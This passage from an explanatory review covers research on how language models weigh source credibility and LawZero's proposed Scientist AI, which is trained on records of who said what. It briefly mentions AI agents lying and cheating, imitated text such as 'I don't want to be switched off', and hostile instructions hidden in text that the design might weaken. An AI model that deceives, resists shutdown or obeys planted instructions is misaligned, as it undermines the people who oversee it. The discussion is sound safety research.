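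*ConflictScore* (2026) reports a small trial in which a similar step barely improved accuracy. A model scored 85.19 on TruthfulQA when it first assessed how trustworthy its documents were, and 85.03 when it did not.

Learn2Discern measures whether models treat sources sensibly, but it can't measure calibration because the researchers assigned true and false figures to outlets regardless of reputation. Respected outlets were therefore correct about as rarely as poor ones. A model that trusted the respected outlets more would have scored better on source discernment without becoming more accurate.

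How much the model's answer changes also depends on how far the outlet's figure is from the model's first answer. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring where the model's estimate falls between one source's figure and the average of the others. If one source's figure is 100, the others average 60 and the model's estimate is 70, its reliance on that source is (70 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 25%.

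Models respond more to a label that states reliability as a number, which they can use without knowing the outlet. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source and told models how often that source was correct. Google's Gemma followed the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when told the source was 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time when told it was 90% reliable. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while GPT-5.4's changed comparatively little. Gemma's 58.6% is not necessarily too high, because the best response also depends on how sure the model was of its own answer.

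### Two sources side by side

Source names have a much larger effect when a model has to choose between two documents. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, asking which had higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured particular outlets. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to agree with one another.

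The model has to recognise the name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but only 53% under its social media handle, "@apfactcheck". This matters for labels made from web addresses or account names, which don't always resemble the publisher's name.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented sources so that the reputations of real ones wouldn't affect the results. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event, and measured how the probability of each answer changed when they added sources. All the models favoured a table with a source over one without. Most ranked government agencies above newspapers, and both above private individuals and social media users.

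Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse these preferences. A simple calculation shows why this is a mistake. Suppose one source is right 90% of the time and another 60%, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers. When they disagree, the probability that the better source is right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6} \approx 86\%$$

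Copying the weaker source's claim adds no evidence, so the figure should stay at 86%. Even if each repetition came from a separate source that was also right 60% of the time, it would take six such sources to outweigh the better one.

Models didn't always favour the sources they said they preferred. Schuster and colleagues compared each model's stated preference for one kind of source with the preference it showed when resolving a conflict between two tables. In 38 of 195 comparisons, both preferences were clear but opposite. When the models could also answer that the question "can't be answered", most seldom did, although only the sources gave them a reason to choose one table over the other.

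Models thus seem better at ranking sources side by side than at deciding how much to believe one source alone. In the SMeL Test, models also made few errors when *Britannica* contradicted the fan fiction and many when the fan fiction appeared alone. The experiments differ in other ways, so this interpretation is tentative. The difference between the two skills matters for calibration because a ranking doesn't provide a probability. A model could rank every newspaper above every forum and still be 20 percentage points too confident in both. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) likewise warns against taking sensitivity to source cues as a sign of factual correctness.

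### A track record in the prompt

The experiments in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* come closer to a calibration test because they gave the models each source's track record. In an invented village, two informants forecast the river level weekly for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times. The models then estimated how likely various claims were when one informant or the other endorsed them.

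| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

*Extra confidence, in percentage points, when the more accurate informant endorsed a claim rather than the less accurate one. From *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*.*

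If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, a model should have about 90% confidence in a forecast from the better informant and about 50% in one from the other. The difference should be around 40 points, or slightly less because the record is short. Sonnet and Qwen came close to this, and the other models gave the record too little weight.

The reasons may differ between models. When asked how often the better informant had been right, GPT-5 gave an average of about 14 weeks, when the correct number was 18. A 14-week record would justify a difference of only about 21 points, close to the 19 GPT-5 showed, so it may have misjudged the source. Haiku recalled all 18 weeks but showed a difference of only 30 points, which looks more like a failure to use the information it had recalled.

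The other claims explained local events, such as a summer fever blamed on goat pens or on the spirits of a burial ground. Five of the six models gave weight to the forecasting record when the proposed cause was natural, but all six gave it almost none when the cause was spiritual. This could be partly because the models assigned spiritual claims a probability near zero to begin with. But the difference persisted in four of the five models when the prompt described a world where spirits exist.

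It seems reasonable not to treat a river forecaster as an authority on ghosts, but it is less clear why GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave the record as much weight on the cause of a fever as on the river. The study doesn't establish what caused the fever, so it can't show which models were right.

Models' preference for a named source can also depend on the subject. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, models preferred *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers. A single credibility grade for the journal would not capture this difference.

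### Whose ratings are correct?

Outside artificial experiments, somebody has to decide which outlets are reliable. Researchers often rely on NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations that rate news sites.

*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared NewsGuard's ratings of 2,302 sites with ratings by three older models, based on the text of each site's homepage. The models' ratings matched 85% to 97% of NewsGuard's "unreliable" ratings. They matched fewer of its "reliable" ratings, and GPT-4o mini rated a third of the reliable sites unreliable. Among sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, all three models misclassified right-leaning ones substantially more often than others.

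*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three models' ratings of 47 American and German outlets with expert ratings and public opinion. The models agreed closely with the experts and less consistently with the public. For American outlets, the models' ratings came closest to the views of centre-left respondents, while the German results were more varied.

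An outlet's name can be enough to produce such ratings. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave an image-reading model screenshots of the same articles under eight newspaper names. The model's credibility judgements correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, though with only eight outlets the true correlation could be much lower. The model rated the *Daily Mail* as credible, while Media Bias/Fact Check gives it a low rating. A respected name could also outweigh warning signs in the article.

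Outlet names also contributed to a political skew in the study by Khan and colleagues. For each of 3,855 news events, the models chose one of three articles: left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlet names shifted their choices noticeably. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes increased the skew.

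Credibility ratings are contestable judgements, so a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. NewsGuard considers corrections policies and transparency, which a model can't always determine from a homepage. Media Bias/Fact Check considers an outlet's traffic and longevity as well as its accuracy, so a model that just favoured large, old newspapers would agree with it to some extent. Different rating systems broadly agree with one another, which suggests that they measure something real, but they could also share a bias.

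The political pattern could come from the models, the raters or the sample of sites. Loru and colleagues found that models associated politically charged terms such as "deep state" with unreliable sites, so the models may have been reacting partly to vocabulary. Researchers would have to check a sample of each outlet's claims to find out whose judgement is better. They would also need to do this for calibration, because a rating of "reliable" doesn't show whether an outlet is right 80% or 95% of the time. Until then, a developer who uses such ratings as training labels also adopts the raters' standards.

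### Training a model to weigh sources

Finetuning can make a model give more weight to credibility labels. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled each document in a prompt as having high, medium or low credibility. They then finetuned models on about 15,000 examples of labelled documents. GPT-3.5 wrote many of the target answers, which explained how the documents' content and labels supported the correct answer.

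One of their tests used 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes. Real articles were labelled as more credible than fake ones, and at least half the articles were fake.

| Model | No labels | Labels only | Labels and finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9 | 21.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.4 | 22.7 | 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | 31.5 | 61.3 |

*Correct answers in per cent, from Pan and colleagues.*

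Labels had mixed effects on models without this training. They raised ChatGPT's score from 23.1% to 40.8% but lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's from 43.0% to 27.9%. Some of the improvement after finetuning probably came from practice at answering questions, since a model with ordinary finetuning scored 38.3% with the labels.

The labels in this test also reliably indicated which articles were fake, so the trained models could follow them without having to work out which sources deserved a high grade. If the labels were wrong, the same training could make a model easier to mislead.

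Schuster and colleagues addressed a narrower problem, the influence of repeated claims on models. Their finetuning method reduced that influence by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original source preferences. These figures don't show whether those preferences were worth keeping.

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge a source's reliability from its past answers. The sources were other language models, or "peers", rather than publications. A model saw how its peers had answered five earlier questions, then read their answers to a new one.

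Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, improved accuracy without teaching the models to use this history. The team showed this by swapping the peers' roles during testing, so that the peer with the good record now gave wrong answers. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but a small Qwen model's accuracy on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, presumably because it was judging the new answers directly.

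The team then split the task in two. The model first sees only the history, describes each peer and names the most reliable one, and it earns a reward if it is right. It then reads the new question and answers using that description in place of the history. Accuracy on the same maths problems rose from 86.5% to 100%. When the team gave the reward without splitting the task, accuracy fell, because the model found shortcuts in the current answers instead of studying the history.

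The gains on harder questions were smaller. When three peers gave deliberately misleading answers, a larger Qwen model improved from 78.9% to 90.0% on one test and from 62.5% to 70.0% on another, though the second had only 40 questions. Gemini 3 Flash, which used the two steps without extra training, lost more than 40% of its accuracy when the peers' roles were swapped. So it was relying on the peers' record, which also makes it vulnerable when a good source starts giving wrong answers.

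In the misleading version, the good peer was always right, so a model could do well by finding that peer and copying its answers. Copying would work poorly with an outlet that is right 60% of the time. Zhou and colleagues scored the models' answers but not their confidence, so the results don't show whether the models had learned how much to trust each peer.

### What about labels in pretraining?

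Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest pretraining with web addresses as a possible remedy for the failures in the SMeL Test. They didn't test the idea, and no study seems to have measured whether source labels in pretraining make a language model better calibrated about sources.

MeCo improved benchmark accuracy, and MAPLE tested whether models gave the right answer for a country. The artificial-grammar study found that labels left calibration about the same, but it measured predictions of the next symbol, and its sources contained no claims that could be true or false.

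A direct test would be to train three models on the same text in the same order, one with each document's real source label, one with no labels, and one with labels shuffled between documents. Comparing the models with real and shuffled labels would show whether any benefit comes from the source information rather than from an extra line at the top of each document. Training for all three would also include some unlabelled text, as in MeCo.

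The training text would include invented outlets that are right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. They would all write in the same style, so that only the label distinguished them. Other documents would confirm or contradict some of their claims, so the model could learn which outlets are accurate. The researchers would then present new claims that the training text doesn't settle and ask the model how likely each is to be true.

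The gap $g_s$ for each outlet would measure how well calibrated the model is. With 100 claims from an outlet that is right 60% of the time, the measured accuracy would typically be off by about 5 points. That is precise enough to show that 80% confidence is too high, but not that 65% is. With 1,000 claims, the error would be about 1.5 points.

The researchers would also ask the model how reliable each outlet is. If the model trained on labelled text correctly estimated that an outlet was right 60% of the time but gave its claims 80% confidence, it would have learned about the source in pretraining without learning to use that knowledge. They should repeat the questions without labels, and again after training the model as an assistant, to see whether either change removes the benefit.

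Some test claims should be written more persuasively than others, because a model may respond to the writing rather than the source. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar control for tests with conflicting documents. The control would vary dates and provenance while keeping the possible answers the same, and count both justified and unjustified changes of answer. If only justified changes were counted, a model that had become easier to persuade could look like a better judge of sources.

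## Would it help to record who said what?

The experiments so far attach a label to a whole document and train a model to predict the document's words. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead propose a design called Scientist AI. Its training data records that somebody made a claim, and the model learns to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

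The design comes from LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. The team's main aim is safety, and they want a system that makes predictions without acquiring goals of its own. The design also addresses the confusion between facts and hearsay.

### From text to records

The first step, contextualization, turns raw text into statements that are each true or false. Most are communication acts, which record that a particular person or organisation said something, along with the source, venue and date. The paper's example is the claim in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The claim is false, but it did appear in the FAQ in 2025, and that is all the communication act records.

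The factual form is for direct measurements, program output, and proven statements. It is also for hypotheses, which are statements about the world whose truth the model has to estimate.

| Raw text | Record | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A weather station's log | The station measured 21.4°C at noon on 3 May 2024 | Factual |
| The vaccine paper | A 1998 paper in *The Lancet* suggested that the vaccine is linked to autism | Communication act |
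| Its retraction | *The Lancet* announced in 2010 that it was retracting the paper | Communication act |
| *War and Peace* | Tolstoy wrote in an 1869 novel that Pierre Bezukhov crossed the battlefield at Borodino | Communication act |
| "Hello!" | A forum user wrote "Hello!" | Communication act |

*Invented illustrations of the two forms.*

If the training data records who said what, the vaccine paper and its retraction no longer contradict each other, because it is true that both were published. The model still has to infer whether the vaccine causes autism.

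Recording who said what also still requires a person or program to judge genre. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the record of each communication act includes whether the speaker is making a claim. Tolstoy wasn't claiming that Pierre existed, and *The Onion* wasn't claiming that people should eat rocks. A program that recorded the rock story as a sincere claim would make the same mistake as a classifier that labels it as news, though the model could still conclude that the claim is false.

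It is also hard to decide whether to record a claim as a fact or as a communication act. According to *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the design, even claims in scientific papers count as communication acts. Yet LawZero's account gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, and people know this mainly from scientific papers. The choice matters because the model treats factual records as true, so no later evidence can lower the probability of a false claim recorded as fact, though the claim would remain open to doubt if it were recorded as a communication act.

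Contextualization should make forged labels less effective. If someone types "URL: en.wikipedia.org" at the top of a forum post, the record should show that a forum user wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to weaken hostile instructions hidden in text too, but they don't rule out attacks on the program that does the rewriting.

### Claims instead of documents

A document label covers everything in the document, so a label on *War and Peace* would apply equally to Napoleon's presence at Borodino and to Pierre's. If each claim were recorded separately, the two could get different probabilities, because histories and letters also place Napoleon there, while Pierre appears only in the novel and in writing about it.

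A record of who said what can presumably contain another such record. For example, news articles about the glue mistake said that Google's summary had recommended glue. A model that kept the articles' claims separate from the summary's wouldn't count the articles as further recommendations of glue.

The training target also changes. Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and estimates the probability that $y$ is true, written $Q(y \mid x)$. In LawZero's example, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor might assign it a probability of 0.05. An ordinary language model can also compute a probability for that sentence, but the number reflects how likely people are to write it.

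The Predictor's estimates should approach the Bayesian posterior:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

$P_0$ is the prior, the probabilities before any data, which are higher for simpler explanations. $D_n$ is the set of $n$ records in the training data. An ideal Predictor would therefore answer as a perfect reasoner would after considering every record.

Changing what the model is trained to predict may matter more than rewriting the text. Slocum and colleagues' models absorbed claims from documents that began with a disclaimer, so a model that learned to predict the words after "The FAQ stated that" might absorb the claim too.

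### Two reports about a bridge

The Predictor treats the truth of a claim as a hidden variable to infer from the records. Suppose a newspaper and a forum user both report that a bridge is closed. Each source always says either "closed" or "open". The newspaper is right 90% of the time and the forum user 60%, whether the bridge is open or closed. Before reading either report, the model gives a 20% chance that the bridge is closed.

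Let $T$ mean that the bridge is closed, and let $A$ and $B$ be the reports from the newspaper and the forum user. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

$$\frac{P(T \mid A, B)}{P(\text{not } T \mid A, B)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(A \mid \text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(B \mid T, A)}{P(B \mid \text{not } T, A)}$$

The odds start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The newspaper's report multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which gives 2.25 and a probability of 69%. If the forum user looked at the bridge independently, the second report multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the probability rises to 77%.

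If the forum user copied the newspaper instead, they would have written "closed" whether or not the bridge was closed. The last factor is then 1, so the post adds no evidence.

| What the model has read | Odds | Probability that the bridge is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 20% |
| The newspaper | 2.25 | 69% |
| The newspaper and an independent post | 3.38 | 77% |
| The newspaper and a post with a 50% chance of being a copy | 2.57 | 72% |
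| The newspaper and a copy of it | 2.25 | 69% |

Whether one source copied the other is a hidden variable too, and the records contain evidence about it. An earlier report can't be a copy of a later one, and a shared misspelling makes copying more likely.

Ignoring the possibility that sources copied one another can lead to large errors when there are many sources. Suppose a model starts with odds of one in a million that the Earth is flat and then reads 40 posts saying so, each from someone it considers right 60% of the time. If it treats the posts as independent, they multiply the odds by about 11 million, and the model becomes 92% confident that the Earth is flat. If 39 of the posts are copies of the first, the odds should rise only to 1.5 in a million.

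*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, uses a similar flood of flat-Earth text to argue for contextualization. They expect an ordinary model to start claiming that the Earth is flat, whereas a model trained on communication acts would learn more about the people who claim it. The calculation suggests that recording the speakers isn't enough for this, and that the model must also recognise what the posts have in common. Bengio offers one such explanation in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He says the people who claim the Earth is flat belong to a group with false beliefs, which fits better with everything else we know about the planet than a flat Earth does.

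A real model would also have to estimate how reliable each source is. Suppose a new outlet is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that careful outlets are right 90% of the time and careless ones 50% of the time. The model should expect 70% of the outlet's claims to be true. If a measurement then contradicts one of them, the chance that the outlet is careful falls to one in six, because a careless outlet is five times as likely to make the error. The model should expect only about 57% of the outlet's other claims to be true.

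GPT-3 learned to prefer the more reliable of two news sources in Berglund and colleagues' experiment, without any explicit variable for truth. But the experiment didn't test whether the model could discount a copied claim.

### Explaining text instead of imitating it

People write to persuade, entertain or get something they want. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio argues that a model trained to imitate their text picks up patterns that carry those goals. In Scientist AI, "I don't want to be switched off" would enter the data as something a particular person wrote. Training would push the model to explain why the person wrote it rather than write such things itself. Users would then ask questions in the factual form, which is about the world rather than what somebody would say.

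The hidden variables that the model uses to explain a record must include whether each claim asserted in the record is true. This requirement is meant to keep truth central to the model's explanations. A component called the Explainer proposes other hidden variables, such as the speaker's beliefs, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true.

Some simplified mathematics shows why this could help. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model gives to a claim $x$. Let $a_1$ be the probability that a source asserts $x$ if it is true, and $a_0$ the probability that it does so if $x$ is false. The probability of the record is then

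$$P(\text{source said } x) = \pi a_1 + (1 - \pi) a_0$$

and its slope with respect to $\pi$ is $a_1 - a_0$. Training makes the recorded events more probable, so it pushes $\pi$ up when this slope is positive. In the bridge example, the slope is 0.8 for the newspaper and 0.2 for the forum user. For a source that would make the claim regardless, it is zero. In ordinary unlabelled pretraining, the same sentence pushes the model towards repeating it, whoever wrote it.

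Bengio and colleagues expect facts about the world to become the main explanations for statements because fewer of them are needed. A single property of a chemical compound can explain what many authors say about it in different contexts, whereas explaining those statements by their authors' habits requires a separate explanation for each one.

A simple explanation can still be false, as in the mathematics experiments where the errors followed a learnable rule. If many websites repeat one conspiracy theory, a single false claim could explain thousands of records. The theory's conflicts with measurements and other sources would have to outweigh that simplicity.

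The model could still imitate. The researchers argue that a good Predictor could in principle reproduce an ordinary language model's predictions if someone asked it how likely each possible token is to come next in a text. Users could ask for imitation, but the model wouldn't normally answer that way.

### Calibrated to the evidence

The training objective measures how far the Predictor's answers are from the posterior, and is zero only when they match it on every question. Unsupported confidence therefore raises the loss. The design also excludes any training signal based on the effects of an answer, so the model gets no reward for telling users what they want to hear. The researchers call the resulting answers honest, even though they can be wrong when the data is poor.

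The paper pays special attention to unjustified certainty. For a chosen tolerance $\rho$, the Predictor fails on a question if

$$Q(y \mid x) > 1 - \frac{\rho}{2} \quad \text{while} \quad P_n(y \mid x) < 1 - \rho$$

or if it makes the mirror-image mistake about an unlikely statement. With $\rho = 0.1$, the Predictor fails if it answers with more than 95% confidence when the posterior is below 90%. The researchers prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training. However, the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior, which is the difficult part.

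Matching the posterior also doesn't guarantee calibration in the usual sense. If the prior makes copying much rarer than it is, the posterior could assign too much probability to widely repeated claims, and a perfect Predictor would reproduce the error. More data could correct this, but only if some of it shows which claims were true or which sources copied.

### Would the factual form mean "true"?

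Outside mathematics and the formal sciences, most text consists of people telling each other things. On history or psychology, the model might see almost no records of the form "X is true", so it might not learn what that form means there. It could come to treat "X is true" as meaning something like "respected sources say X".

Bengio and colleagues reply that the required truth variable trains the model on the factual form for every subject people make claims about. They also expect the meaning to carry over because both forms use the same words for a claim, and because the claim's truth has to fit with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements.

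A model can't learn which sources are reliable just by predicting their reports. In the bridge example, suppose the model had the probabilities reversed, so that it starts with an 80% chance that the bridge is closed and takes the newspaper to be right 10% of the time and the forum user 40%. Every possible pair of independent reports is exactly as likely as under the original numbers, so the model can't use the reports to determine which version is correct. It also needs some direct observations of bridges, or a prior expectation that people are right more often than wrong.

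The researchers treat the transfer of meaning as an assumption that needs testing. They suggest asking pairs of questions that differ only in form, such as whether something is true and whether somebody said it. Other tests would check whether answers survive paraphrase and translation, and whether the factual form works on subjects the model has seen mostly in reports of what somebody said.

### Claims with no truth value

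Some sentences may be neither true nor false. "Red is the best color" looks like a factual claim but expresses a preference, and philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true. The researchers reply that a record of who said such things is still sound, because people on all sides can agree on whether somebody said them. They limit their accuracy argument to claims that are either true or false, and they don't promise that the model would discover moral truths.

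This reply works for storing the sentences, but the system still has to determine which of them should have a truth variable. If it assigned one to "red is the best color", it could report the popularity of red as the probability of a fact.

### Too many possibilities to calculate

The bridge calculation covered only one claim. With $n$ hidden variables there are $2^n$ combinations of true and false. For 300 variables that is about $10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so exact inference over the contents of the web is impossible.

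Scientist AI would approximate it by having the Explainer propose a few relevant hidden statements for each question, sampling whether they are true, and averaging the resulting predictions. The quality of the answer depends on what the Explainer proposes. If the Explainer never proposes that one website copied another, the average may count a copied claim twice.

The researchers also recommend safety margins. If the Predictor's answers are usually within 2 percentage points of the posterior, a system that may act only when a risk is below 10% should wait for an answer below 8%. When the uncertainty is too large, it should decline to answer. But they leave measuring the approximation error to future work, so it isn't yet known how wide the margin should be.

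*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post about an earlier account of the design, argues that no amount of data lets a model identify causes unless it also makes causal assumptions or acts on the world. It also warns that training on human text brings back the risk of imitation. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before effects.

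The 2026 paper adopts that assumption. Dates can rule out some copying, since Monday's article can't have copied Tuesday's post. But they don't show whether Tuesday's post copied the article, drew on the same press release or came from someone who visited the bridge.

### Requirements without an algorithm

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. Their theoretical paper reports no experiments, so the rewriting has no measured error rate, and there is no evidence yet that the resulting model would be better calibrated than one trained on ordinary text.

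Searches up to early December 2026 found no published experiment on contextualization, and LawZero's *Research* page listed none as of 25 November. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the core components. According to Be Giant's November magazine article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a system that checks the actions of other AI systems.

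The researchers intend to train the Predictor from scratch, but they suggest that finetuning an existing language model with the new data and objective could provide early evidence. To separate the effects of the two changes, they could train one model on the rewritten records with ordinary next-word prediction and another on the same records with the new objective. If some of the invented sources copied others, the experiment would also show whether either model learns to count a copied claim only once.
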